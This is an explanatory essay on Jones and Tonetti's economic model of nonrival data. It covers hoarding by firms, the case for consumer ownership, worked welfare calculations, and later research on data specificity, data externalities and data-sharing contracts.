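# Nonrivalry of Data: Jones and Tonetti on Sharing versus Hoarding

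## What Jones and Tonetti claim about data

The economics of data studies who controls records such as medical images, driving logs and purchase histories, and how that control affects everyone else. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that many firms can use the same data at once and that society gains when they do, but that a firm that owns data will often keep it from the others. They conclude that an economy would come close to the best feasible outcome if consumers owned the data about themselves and could sell it. The two Stanford economists circulated a draft in October 2018 and a working paper in September 2019, and the *American Economic Review* published the article in September 2020.

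One of Jones and Tonetti's main examples is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A developer trains it on images of possible cancers, each labelled with the pathology report and what later happened to the patient. Each hospital could own its patients' images and train only on those, or competing programs could all learn from the images of every patient in the country or the world.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten hospitals have 100,000 images each. If each hospital keeps its images to itself, its program learns from 100,000, but if all ten share, each program learns from 1,000,000. Sharing requires no new images, and every hospital keeps its original 100,000. Dermatologists can't be shared this way. If there is one per hospital and one hospital brings in all ten, the other nine have none, and no rota can raise the average above one per hospital.

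### Rival, nonrival and excludable

A good is rival if using it uses it up or occupies it, as with a machine or an hour of work. The dermatologists are rival in this sense. The images are nonrival, because any number of people or firms can use them at once without using them up. To show how unusual this is, Jones and Tonetti imagine nonrival machinery, which would let every car worker use the whole industry's stock of equipment at the same time.

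Whether an owner can keep other people away from a good is a separate matter. A good is excludable if law, contract or technology can keep it from others. The distinction comes from public finance, and Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), made it central to the theory of economic growth. For Romer rivalry is a fact about technology alone, while excludability depends on technology and the legal system together. All four combinations exist:

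| | Owner can exclude others | Exclusion is impractical |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A scanner, a dermatologist's hour | A space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Nonrival** | Program code under copyright, a hospital's image archive | Basic scientific research |

The image archive belongs in the same category as the program code. Every developer in the world could train on it, but the hospital can use a password to keep them all out.

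Nonrivalry is an idealisation, as Romer concedes, since even a blueprint is stored on paper or a disk and somebody has to pay for the copy. That cost matters only relative to the cost of the original. Producing a labelled skin image takes a patient, a biopsy and a pathologist's reading, while copying it takes a few seconds. Skills are different, because training a second pathologist costs as much as training the first.

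Romer's later article *When Should We Use Intellectual Property Rights?* describes the trade-off in letting owners exclude others from nonrival goods. People produce too little of these goods when property rights are weak, but strong rights give the owner monopoly power. Jones and Tonetti concentrate on the monopoly side. In their model, data is a by-product of consumption, with one unit of data created for each unit sold, so nobody needs a reward for collecting it.

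### Data and ideas

Jones and Tonetti distinguish data from ideas, which Romer wrote about. They use "information" for anything nonrival that a string of ones and zeros can fully represent. An idea is information that gives instructions for making something, and data is all other information. They write, "An idea is a production function whereas data is a factor of production."

The skin-cancer program is an idea in this sense because it is a procedure that turns a photograph into a diagnosis, and any clinic can run it. The million labelled images are data. They contain no instructions, but a developer needs them to create the program. The same distinction applies to self-driving cars. The data are sensor readings and what expert drivers did in response, and the idea is the set of forecasting rules that engineers estimate from them. In the 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti added that engineers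 could throw the data away once they had estimated the model. They also acknowledged that DNA is a borderline case, because it is literally a set of instructions but medical researchers use it as data.

Jones and Tonetti draw on Romer's account of how nonrivalry affects production. In Romer's example, a hard disk maker spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design for a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design, because both factories can use the same one. If it also doubled the engineering time, and the extra hours produced a 30-megabyte drive, it would make twice as many drives, each holding 50 percent more. That is three times the original storage from twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns, which means that doubling all inputs, including the nonrival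 one, more than doubles output.

Increasing returns also explain why ideas can raise living standards without limit. Jones (2019) illustrates this in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet can make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

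Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to data. A bigger economy generates more data, and if firms share it, each learns from the whole economy. Otherwise, each firm learns only from its own customers and gains nothing from the economy's size.

Data is easier to keep secret than ideas. Engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and ideas eventually spread across borders. This is one reason growth theorists do not expect Luxembourg to be poorer than Germany merely because it is small. A large dataset is easier to encrypt and monitor. Jones and Tonetti observe that the principle of machine learning is public knowledge, while each car company gathers its own driving records and keeps them private. The owner of a dataset therefore has a good chance of withholding it, and for longer than an inventor could withhold an idea.

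### Why a firm would withhold data

Hoarding here means that a firm withholds data from other firms that could use it, to protect its own position. The argument that firms will hoard starts with the gain they forgo by not sharing. When Tesla and its competitors can learn from each other's driving records, all their cars improve, and everyone who rides in one is better off.

Selling data also helps competitors that might replace the seller, because studying a firm's data teaches them about its product and better equips them to win its market. Jones and Tonetti assume that the rate of creative destruction, the replacement of an established firm by a competitor, rises with the share of the firm's data that others use. They do not estimate this link from evidence, though much of the case for hoarding depends on how strong it is.

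Jones and Tonetti explain in an essay for the policy site VoxEU that when a new firm replaces an old one, the knowledge of how to make the product survives and the new firm goes on making it. Society therefore loses little, even though the old firm's shareholders lose their entire investment.

Suppose a diagnostics company is worth $100 million (the figures are again invented). It could sell its images to other developers for $2 million a year, and the images would add the same amount to those developers' output. The sale would also raise the company's yearly chance of losing its market from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. The shareholders refuse because the added risk gives them an expected loss of $3 million a year, which is more than they would earn from the sale. That $3 million would have gone to the owners of the successor, who would collect the same profits from the same product. The economy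 therefore gives up $2 million of output every year to keep the profits with their present owners.

Most firms in the model sell some of their data. They stop when the income from selling a little more equals the added danger from competitors, which usually means they sell much less than would be best for consumers. But when competitors pose hardly any threat, a firm may sell even more than consumers would like.

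A firm overuses its own customers' data. It already holds the records, using them costs it nothing more, and it doesn't bear the customers' discomfort, so it uses all of them. To keep the algebra simple, Jones and Tonetti assume that customers don't respond by shopping elsewhere, which makes overuse somewhat more certain in the model than in a market where people notice and care. A firm that hoards data also unintentionally gives its customers some privacy from everyone else.

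Hospitals could also pool their images by merging. The combined hospital would train a more accurate program on all its patients' images, and neither hospital's shareholders would need to fear the other. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms in their model would want to merge into a single firm for the same reason, which would eliminate competition among them.

### Why it matters who owns the data

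Economists have a standard reason for doubting that initial ownership matters. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) explains it with the example of a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the cattle-raiser forgoes that money if he keeps the third steer. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size, though the law decides who pays whom.

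Under the Coase theorem, when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will put resources to the same use whoever holds the rights at the start. If patients own their skin images, a company that fears replacement can offer each of them money for exclusive access, and at some price they will accept. The company then has the data to itself, as if it had owned the data from the start. The patients have been paid for their property right, but the data is no more widely shared.

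Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that the theorem fails. In their model, consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody would believe the promise. The promise is hard to make because data is nonrival. Someone who sells a file, unlike someone who sells an apple, still has it and can sell it again. In the 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti described the same problem for firms that own data, which cannot charge customers more in return for a promise to use less of it.

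The theorem's failure here would not have surprised Coase, who called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption and noted that real bargains require inspection to check that the parties keep their word. Inspection looks especially hard for data, because a second sale leaves the first buyer's copy untouched. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption that consumers cannot commit to exclusive sales mainly as a way of showing what wide use would bring, and add that companies in the news have often failed to keep their own promises about data. In *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, Liu, Ma and Veldkamp find that professional data sellers similarly cannot rule out later sales to other customers, but that selling by subscription restores much of their market power. Markets can evidently solve some commitment problems. If they solved this one, so that consumers could sell exclusive rights, consumer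 ownership would lose the advantage Jones and Tonetti find in it.

With exclusive deals ruled out, Jones and Tonetti compare three ownership rules, which determine who decides how data is used and sold. Their benchmark is the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the best feasible outcome for consumers. The planner shares data widely but holds some back to protect privacy.

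When consumers own the data, they make a similar calculation for themselves. They have no market position to defend, so they sell to every buyer who pays, until the loss of privacy outweighs the money. They also pay more for products, because the firm no longer gets their data with the purchase. The result is close to the planner's choice, but consumers sell slightly too little data because firms' market power keeps its price down. When firms own the data, they hoard and overuse it, as described above.

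The remaining rule leaves data with firms and bans its sale. It protects privacy but does worst of the three in Jones and Tonetti's main example. Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that such a law protects consumers "in a really costly way". He and Jones think a right to opt out of sales could have much the same effect, because a person who dislikes the sale and receives none of the proceeds has every reason to refuse.

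### What the authors leave out

The only use of data in this model is to improve products. In slides for a March 2020 conference, Jones and Tonetti list what they "purposely left out", including price discrimination, where a seller charges some customers more based on what it knows about them. Data also doesn't help firms or consumers in the model make better-informed decisions about what to buy or what price to set. In the working paper, Jones and Tonetti note that they also leave out insurers' use of health records to refuse cover to people at high risk.

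The model represents privacy only as a general dislike of having one's data used, whatever the reason. Jones and Tonetti call this treatment ad hoc and say that their model "does not provide a complete accounting of the pros and cons" of wide data use. The omission is considerable in the hospital example. Images can train a better diagnostic program with the patients' names removed, and the gain Jones and Tonetti describe would remain. If the names stay attached, every insurer can use the same records to find patients it would rather not cover, because the records are nonrival.

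## How to calculate sharing and welfare under each ownership rule

A calculator is enough to work through the model behind these conclusions. Jones and Tonetti chose its inputs to show how large the forces might be, and they warn against reading the results as estimates for the American economy. The figures here come from their September 2019 working paper, except where the text names another version or extends the calculation.

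### Output and data

Each firm makes one product, using labour and data:

Y = D^η · L

Y is the firm's output, L its number of workers and D the amount of data it uses. The exponent η (eta) is the data elasticity, the percentage rise in output from one percent more data with labour fixed. At the baseline value of 0.06, a firm that doubles its data gets about 4 percent more output from the same workers.

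The firm learns from its own customers and from everyone else's:

D = [αx + (1−α)x̃N] · Y

Each unit sold creates one unit of data, so Y also measures the data each firm's customers generate. Each firm uses a fraction x of the data about its own product, and other firms use a fraction x̃ of that data, which is the sharing rate. N is the number of identical firms. The weight α, set at one half, gives the importance of a firm's own data relative to other firms' data.

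N multiplies only the shared data. If firms use all their own data and share all of it, x and x̃ both equal 1, and the bracket is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 with ten firms and 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 with a hundred. Without sharing, it stays at 0.5 for any number of firms.

Output also feeds back into data. Combining the two equations gives

Y = ([αx + (1−α)x̃N]^η · L)^(1/(1−η))

If the bracket doubles, output rises by 4.2 percent. The extra sales produce 4.2 percent more data, which raises output by another quarter of a percent, and so on. Relative to the first round, the rounds sum to 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1−η), which brings the total gain to 4.5 percent. The feedback is weak at this value of η, but if η reached 1, the rounds would not shrink and output would become infinite.

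Firms trade data through an intermediary, which buys data about every product, combines it into one bundle and sells the same bundle to every firm. Jones and Tonetti assume a single intermediary because nonrivalry rules out perfect competition among intermediaries. Anyone who could buy data at the going price could resell the same unit an unlimited number of times. They let competitors enter at almost no cost, which keeps the intermediary's profit at zero, so each of the N buyers pays only 1/N of the price that the seller receives. When consumers own the data, they sell two licences to the same record, one for the firm that made the product and one for the bundle.

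### The costs of sharing

The first cost is privacy. In a large economy, a person's wellbeing at any moment is

log c − (κ̃/2)x̃²

where c is consumption per person and κ̃ (kappa) is the weight on privacy. Because the sharing rate is squared, the first records shared cost little and the last cost the most. At the baseline κ̃ of 0.20, sharing everything is as bad as losing about 10 percent of consumption. Jones and Tonetti set this weight high on purpose. They cite an experiment by Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) in which most of the MIT students surveyed would give up three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza, but they allow that people may care more about records of everything they buy.

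The full equation has another privacy term, for a firm's use of its own customers' data. Jones and Tonetti divide this term by N, the number of firms, so it is close to zero when there are many firms. A firm's overuse of its own data therefore adds almost nothing to the welfare losses in the model.

The second cost is the risk of replacement:

δ = (δ0/2)x̃²

Here δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which firms lose their markets to newcomers, and δ0 sets how strongly sharing raises it. At the baseline δ0 of 0.4, a firm that sold all its data would face a rate of 20 percent a year, so it would keep its market for five years on average. The firm takes this risk into account, but the planner does not.

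### The three sharing rates

The planner weighs extra output against lost privacy. With many firms, a small increase in sharing raises the logarithm of consumption at the rate η/(1−η) divided by x̃, and adds to the privacy cost at the rate κ̃x̃. The planner stops where the two are equal:

x̃ = √(η/((1−η)κ̃)) = √(0.0638/0.20) = 0.56

Consumers who own their data make the same comparison, but the price they receive understates what the data is worth to society. The reason is the monopoly markup. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between products, and at the baseline value of 4 each firm has enough market power to charge a third more than its costs. To sell one more unit, it has to cut the price of all its other units, so its revenue rises by only three quarters of the price. It will therefore pay only three quarters of what the output from extra data is worth to buyers.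 That fraction, (σ−1)/σ, goes under the root:

x̃ = √(0.0638 × 0.75/0.20) = 0.49

In the online appendix to the published article, Jones and Tonetti derive subsidies that would close the remaining gap. With the baseline inputs, their formulas give a subsidy of about 31 percent on firms' revenue, which would raise sharing to the planner's level, and a subsidy of about 7 percent on the cost of starting a firm.

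A firm that owns data weighs the income from sales against the replacement risk, and Jones and Tonetti's solution is

x̃ = √(2Γρ/((2−Γ)δ0)), where Γ = η(σ−1)/(ε/(ε−1) − ση)

The rate ρ (rho), 2.5 percent a year, measures how much people discount the future. The elasticity ε (epsilon) measures how easily one firm's data can stand in for another's. At 50 the substitution is nearly perfect, which leaves a firm hardly any power over the price of its data. Γ (gamma) is roughly the firm's income from data sales as a share of its profits. It comes to 0.18/(1.020 − 0.24) = 0.23, and the sharing rate is then

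x̃ = √(0.01153/0.7077) = 0.13

The privacy weight does not appear in this formula, so firms that own data would share the same small amount even if customers cared about privacy ten times as much. The solution also implies that, whatever the value of δ0, a firm sells data only until its replacement rate reaches about 0.33 percent a year, or until it has no more data to sell. At that rate it can expect to keep its market for about 300 years, leaving aside other causes of failure, compared with about 21 years under consumer ownership. Much of the hoarding in the model therefore serves to make firms extremely secure against replacement.

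### Welfare and growth

Jones and Tonetti measure each rule by its consumption-equivalent welfare, the fraction of consumption in the planner's outcome that would leave people as well off as they are under the rule. They assume that when the law bans data sales, firms still use all their own data.

| | Sharing rate | Consumption per person | Growth per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 0.56 | 45.3 | 0.79% | 1 |
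| Consumers own data | 0.49 | 44.7 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 0.13 | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Sales banned | 0 | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

The logarithm of welfare is a sum, so the effects of consumption and privacy can be added. Under firm ownership, lower consumption contributes −0.108 and greater privacy contributes +0.030, for a total of −0.078, or welfare of 0.925. Consumption is about 10 percent below the planner's level, and the privacy gain makes up for a little over a quarter of that loss. Nearly nine tenths of the fall in consumption comes from reduced sharing, according to the output formula, and the rest comes from having fewer and larger firms than the planner would choose.

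The ban halves consumption, a surprisingly large effect for an input with an elasticity of 0.06, because the baseline economy has so many firms. About 100,000 firms each learn from all the others, so the bracket in the data equation is about 28,000 under the planner and 0.5 under the ban. Even after that ratio is raised to the power 0.064, output falls by half. With ten firms and the planner's sharing rate, the same calculation gives a loss of about 11 percent. Jones and Tonetti say that their model is more naturally compared to a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, than to a whole economy. Using it that way requires recalculating with the industry's own number of firms instead of reusing the 0.396.

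A ban also slows growth. When firms share data, consumption per person grows at

(1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)) × population growth

The first term, 0.333, is the gain from a wider variety of products, since a larger population can support more firms. The second, 0.064, is the gain from data. Multiplying their sum by population growth of 2 percent a year gives growth of 0.79 percent. The ban removes the second term, which lowers growth to 0.67 percent.

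The data term disappears because firms do not get bigger as the economy grows. Starting a firm takes a fixed amount of labour, so a larger population means more firms of the same size, each with no more data of its own than before.

Letting each firm sell its data to ten others would not restore the lost growth, because the number of firms learning from each dataset would still be ten after the economy doubled. By the output formula, ten full sets of data would raise output once, by about 17 percent. If each firm sold to a quarter of the others, the number of firms learning from each dataset would double with the economy, and the faster growth would return. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti remove the increasing returns inside each firm, so that doubling both its labour and its data only doubles its output. Growth is the same as before, so the boost must come from many firms using the same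 data.

The slower growth lowers the logarithm of the welfare figure by 0.255, although the difference is only 0.13 percentage points a year. The model discounts future wellbeing at ρ minus population growth, which is half a percent a year, so it multiplies any permanent difference in growth by 200. Without the growth term, welfare under the ban would be 0.51.

### Changing the inputs

Jones and Tonetti set the data elasticity, η, by guessing the share of GDP spent on data. In the model, this share equals η/(1−η) × (σ−1)/σ. Their "casual guess" is that the true share is no more than 5 percent, which implies an η of 0.0625, and they treat 10 percent, which implies 0.118, as an upper bound. They settle on 0.06 and also try 0.03 and 0.12.

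Jones and Tonetti check the form of the equation against image recognition, assuming that the error rate is proportional to the number of images raised to the power −β. A Google study by Sun and colleagues (2017) trained programs on 10 million to 300 million images, and Joulin and colleagues (2015) did a similar exercise at Facebook. From these results, Jones and Tonetti get five estimates of β between 0.033 and 0.143. At the average of 0.082, doubling the images cuts errors by 5 to 6 percent. The Google results showed no sign of levelling off.

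In their 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti used this average to set η at 0.08. This assumes that productivity is the inverse of the error rate, so a program with half the errors is twice as productive. By 2019 they had decided that nobody knows the right conversion from error rates to productivity, and they kept the evidence only as support for the power law. They also cite estimates by Hestness and colleagues (2017) that range from 0.07 to 0.35 across speech, translation and images. The highest estimates could not be used for η in the model, because when σ is 4, firm size has no limit if η is 0.25 or more.

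Privacy and replacement risk are even less certain, so Jones and Tonetti vary κ̃ and δ0 between 0.02 and 0.99. With η at 0.06, welfare under consumer ownership averages 5.5 percent higher than under firm ownership, and in the worst case it is 0.2 percent lower. The average gain is 2.9 percent when η is 0.03 and 8.2 percent when it is 0.12, and the largest loss in any case is 0.7 percent. These averages weight every combination of inputs equally, which is a simplifying assumption.

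Firm ownership gives the highest welfare when replacement risk is low enough that firms share about as much data as the planner would. The first row of the table below shows Jones and Tonetti's baseline, and the other rows apply their formulas to smaller values of δ0.

| δ0 | Yearly replacement rate if a firm sells everything | Firms' sharing rate | Welfare, firms own data | Welfare, consumers own data |
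|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.13 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.26 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.57 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.977 | 0.984 |

Firms reach the planner's sharing rate of 0.56 when δ0 is about 0.02. Below that, they sell too much data, and if δ0 falls a little further, consumer ownership again gives higher welfare. Firm ownership compares more favorably when consumers dislike sharing more, because the planner then shares less while firms share the same amount. With κ̃ at 0.99, the planner shares only 0.25, and firms match that when δ0 is about 0.10.

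In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti attribute the cases where firm ownership does better to chance combinations of inputs. This describes the model fairly, because its firms ignore privacy and can reach the right sharing rate only by accident. But it doesn't show that low replacement risk is rare in practice, and the large advantage of consumer ownership disappears when δ0 is one twentieth of Jones and Tonetti's value.

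### Which version a figure comes from

Some accounts of the model give welfare as 0.989 under consumer ownership, 0.892 under firm ownership and 0.343 under a ban on sharing. These results come from the 2018 draft, which set η at 0.08, σ at 5 and ρ at 0.03. The March 2020 slides repeat them next to the newer 2019 inputs, so they can be mistaken for updated results. The growth rates in the slides are 0.67 percent with sharing and 0.50 percent without it, which match σ = 5. The 2019 inputs would give 0.79 and 0.67 percent.

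The appendix to the published article has the same formulas for the sharing rates as the 2019 paper. The American Economic Association (2020), summarising the published version, reports that firms sell competitors 25 percent of the data that consumers would choose to sell. The 2019 figures give 26 percent. Readers can get the exact published values from the code in Jones and Tonetti's *Replication files for "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data"* (2020), which reproduces every table and figure in the article.

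## How to check whether the assumptions fit a given case

Consumer ownership does so well in these calculations because of assumptions that hold in some markets but not in others. Someone judging a proposal to make hospitals or search engines share data needs to ask whether other firms could use the data, whether one person's records reveal things about other people, whether anyone would still collect the data, and whether people could sell it in practice.

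### Is other firms' data useful?

Jones and Tonetti assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research group, objects that most data is worth far more to the firm that collected it than to anyone else. It cites interviews in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University's law school asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor. Nicholas and Weinberg compared the task to trying to "use furniture to reproduce the office building it came from". Another example is the bankruptcy of Caesars Entertainment. Assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but the ombudsman expected it to be hard to sell, because a buyer would struggle to combine it with a programme of its own.

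The Center for Growth and Opportunity also claims that if Tesla cannot use data from Uber and Waymo, a term in the production function becomes zero and the function is undefined. This is a mistake, because the model adds a firm's own data to other firms' data, so a firm without shared data still produces, as it does under a ban on data sales. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti try a version that multiplies the two, in which a firm without shared data would produce nothing, but their main results do not use it.

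The worry about specificity survives the mistake, and simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. When firms own the data in the baseline example, there are about 87,000 of them and each sells 13 percent of its data. Suppose that a firm can learn from only M of the others. With labour per firm and the number of products fixed, a ban on sales leaves this fraction of consumption:

(0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13 × M))^0.064

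| Useful sources (M) | Fall in consumption under a ban |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 87,000 | 45% |

A market with ten useful sources therefore gains much less from sharing than the headline figures suggest. But sharing can still matter a lot when data is partly specific to the firm that owns it. If all 87,000 firms had useful data, but each record were worth only a hundredth as much to other firms as to its owner, a ban on sharing would still cut consumption by about 26 percent.

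There is some evidence that data transfers badly even inside one company. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Bajari and colleagues (2018) of Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon gathered more weeks of data on that product, but having more products in the same category hardly helped.

The best reply is that close competitors are a special case. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* that firms with the same customers are solving nearly the same prediction problem, so each firm's data is directly relevant to the others' decisions. Two hospitals trying to detect the same cancer are in this position, unlike Facebook and a furniture shop. If this is right, data is most useful to the firms its owner has most reason to fear.

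Even useful data may eventually stop helping. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) treat data as a way to reduce forecast errors, which cannot fall below zero, so the returns to data are bounded. Under the power law with an elasticity of 0.06, ten doublings of a firm's data raise its output by 52 percent, and each further doubling adds about 4 percent. If each doubling instead brought half the gain of the one before, all doublings together would add only about 8 percent. Jones and Tonetti reply that they chose the power law for convenience and suspect that the one-off gains from sharing would remain if returns were bounded. That seems plausible when firms have little data, but the permanent boost to growth would be much harder to defend.

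In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how much Microsoft's Bing could gain from its rival Google's data. They took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing, followed them for a year, and measured how much more often people clicked the top result as Bing handled more searches for the same term. They counted only improvements that came from a change in the top result. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same amount. By their estimate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

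The researchers combined this with a field experiment on 2,354 desktop users, which measured how readily people change search engines. They calculated that Google's share of the American desktop market would stay at 88.9 percent and that consumers would gain about one cent a year each. Most people would not notice that Bing had improved. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they detected no significant loss of users, although they could not rule out a drop of up to 9 percentage points.

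Allcott and colleagues call the estimate from Bing's records more speculative than the experiment, since it comes from new search terms and needs strong assumptions. It also concerns a rival that already has a lot of data. A newcomer would gain more, because the same estimates imply that a search engine improves by 6.1 points when it goes from one search for a term to 5,000. For Google and Bing, the result weakens both parts of the case against hoarding, because sharing would bring consumers little and would threaten Google so little that fear of being replaced would give it little reason to keep its data secret.

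### Does one person's data reveal other people's?

Consumers who own their data weigh the payment for it only against their own loss of privacy. But a sale often affects other people's privacy too, because people resemble each other. Economists call this effect a data externality.

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same tastes, so that either one's purchase history shows what both would pay. A shop with that information would set personal prices and gain $15 a year, while Ann and Ben would lose $10 each through higher prices and purchases they no longer make. The shop offers Ann $11, which more than covers her loss, and she accepts. It now knows Ben's tastes as well, so he has nothing left to protect and sells his own history for $1. The shop has paid $12 for data worth $15 to it, and Ann and Ben have received $12 for a combined loss of $20. If they had bargained together, they would have asked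 for at least $20, and the shop would not have bought the data.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The Economics of Social Data*, analyse a company that buys data from many such people and sells it to a producer. The company has to pay each person only for the harm their own record adds once it has everyone else's. As it buys from more people, each record adds less, so each payment shrinks. Acemoglu and co-authors make a related argument in *Too Much Data*. Under these conditions, giving consumers ownership leads to too much sharing, the opposite of hoarding.

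This also changes what the pizza experiment with MIT students shows, since the email addresses belonged to their friends, who got no pizza. Bergemann and colleagues argue more generally that a low price for data need not mean that people value privacy little.

A defender of wide sharing can answer that data externalities are often good, as when a patient's skin image helps doctors diagnose strangers. Bergemann and colleagues find that a market can produce too little sharing as well as too much, depending on what people have in common. When many people have similar tastes and already know them well, pooling their data mainly helps the seller set prices, and collecting the data is profitable even though it does harm. When tastes differ but people make the same mistakes about them, perhaps because they saw the same misleading advertisement, comparing their records can correct the error. Everyone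 then learns what they really want, but the company that pools the data may be unable to profit from it.

The company in their model also has a reason to remove names. If consumers look alike at the outset, the company sells anonymous data whenever sharing identities would reduce the total gains to buyers and sellers. The producer then learns about the market as a whole but cannot set personal prices. So it matters a great deal whether a data buyer wants to improve a product or set each customer's price.

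Companies can overuse data even without a data externality. Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, find this in a growth model where consumers own their data and take account of the harm to their privacy. Unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model, companies use data for research rather than directly in production. Monopoly pricing leads them to employ too few researchers and compensate by using more data, whereas market power in the earlier model reduced sharing. Cong and colleagues propose subsidising research wages or the innovating companies, since direct limits on data would slow growth.

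### Will anyone still collect the data?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every purchase creates data automatically, so a rule that forces firms to share can reduce the supply of data only by changing how much people consume. They acknowledge that firms also collect data on purpose. Tesla gets driving records from its customers' journeys, while Waymo has built artificial towns to test its cars.

Suppose a company could spend $5 million on test drives, and the recordings would be worth $4 million to it and $2 million to each of three competitors. If the competitors can demand free copies, the company won't make the recordings, and the industry loses data worth $10 million. If the company can charge each competitor $1 million, the recordings are worth $7 million to it, so it makes them. When data is expensive to collect, a rule that requires companies to share it therefore needs to let them charge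 for it.

The danger looks smaller for search engines, which record clicks while serving their users. Tech Brew (2025) reported in February that the US Department of Justice wanted Google to share data with rivals for ten years, sell its Chrome browser and end its agreements to be the default search engine on other companies' products. In September 2025 the court refused to order the sale of Chrome but told Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to give smaller ones search data with personal details removed. Google would have little reason to stop recording clicks under either rule, though it might invest less in features whose main benefit is better data. The larger doubt, based on estimates by Allcott and colleagues, is whether such rules would help Bing much.

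Sometimes data exists only if the people it describes agree to its collection. Jones and Tonetti cite Miller and Tucker (2017), who found that genetic testing spread more when privacy rules gave patients control over further disclosure. A rule that made hospitals share test results without consent could therefore discourage testing and leave researchers with fewer results to study.

Competitors might also share voluntarily, which would make a duty to share unnecessary. The European Commission said in 2020 that they were not sharing enough, partly for fear of losing a competitive edge. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, show that this fear can be justified. In their model, two firms use data to offer personalized prices. If the firms share all their data, they compete harder for each customer, so consumers gain and profits fall. But the firms can share data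 about only some customers in a way that raises profits and leaves no consumer worse off.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, design a contract for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions. Suppose two hotel-booking sites sell to 40 and 30 percent of their visitors, and either could sell to 44 percent with all the data. The contract gives the first site all the data and the second just enough to reach 33 percent. Visitors have no new reason to prefer either site, and both make 10 percent more sales. Neither site can gain by withholding data from the pool. In tests on real hotel data, firms benefited most when the prediction task was hard or they started with similar amounts of data.

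This contract reduces hoarding but doesn't end it. Total profits would be higher if both sites had all the data, but the larger site would lose customers to the smaller one and might refuse to share. The contract also depends on the sites' records being interchangeable, so the problem of specificity applies to it too.

Agreements like this can end if some members would do better by leaving together. Tang and colleagues call an exchange stable when no group of firms would gain by leaving to share only among themselves if the remaining firms responded by sharing everything with each other. They prove that a stable exchange always exists when all customers go to the most accurate firm. When customers respond more gradually, a stable exchange may not exist. A firm can then win some customers with a small improvement, so it will accept a lopsided deal that would be worthless in a winner-takes-all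 market. Such deals keep breaking up larger agreements.

The two papers also differ in what firms can gain. Better predictions increase total sales in the hotel example, but in Tang and colleagues' model, firms divide a fixed market, so one firm's gain is always another's loss. Tang and colleagues find that groups can restore stability by splitting their revenue equally. Competition authorities might well object, since firms that pool their revenue have less reason to compete.

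### Can people really sell their data?

Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers are in a strong position. Sellers set the price of data and buyers accept it, a sale takes no time, and nobody can sell exclusive rights. Real sellers may have none of these advantages.

The time each sale takes can keep people from selling their data. Suppose a person's purchase history is worth 50 cents a year to each of 40 firms. If each sale takes five minutes and she values her time at $15 an hour, she would give up $1.25 worth of time to earn 50 cents, so she sells to nobody. An intermediary that arranged all 40 sales at once could offer her up to $20 for the same five minutes. This solves the time problem, but it gives the intermediary bargaining power unless competitors can enter easily, as they can in the model.

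Market power can also make sharing harmful. Kirpalani and Philippon, in *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms*, study consumers who share data about their tastes with a platform, which sells it to merchants. The data helps consumers find products that suit them, but it also gives the platform more power over merchants, so fewer merchants may enter the market. Individual consumers don't take this effect into account, so together they share more data than is efficient.

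Exclusive deals would remove the main advantage of consumer ownership. Even without them, ownership may matter less than access, as Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2018. Jones and Tonetti reply that ownership is likely to influence who gets access. They also cite Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2019), who find that whether the firm or consumers should own the data depends on how valuable it is to the firm and how well consumers can make money from it. That analysis leaves out nonrivalry.

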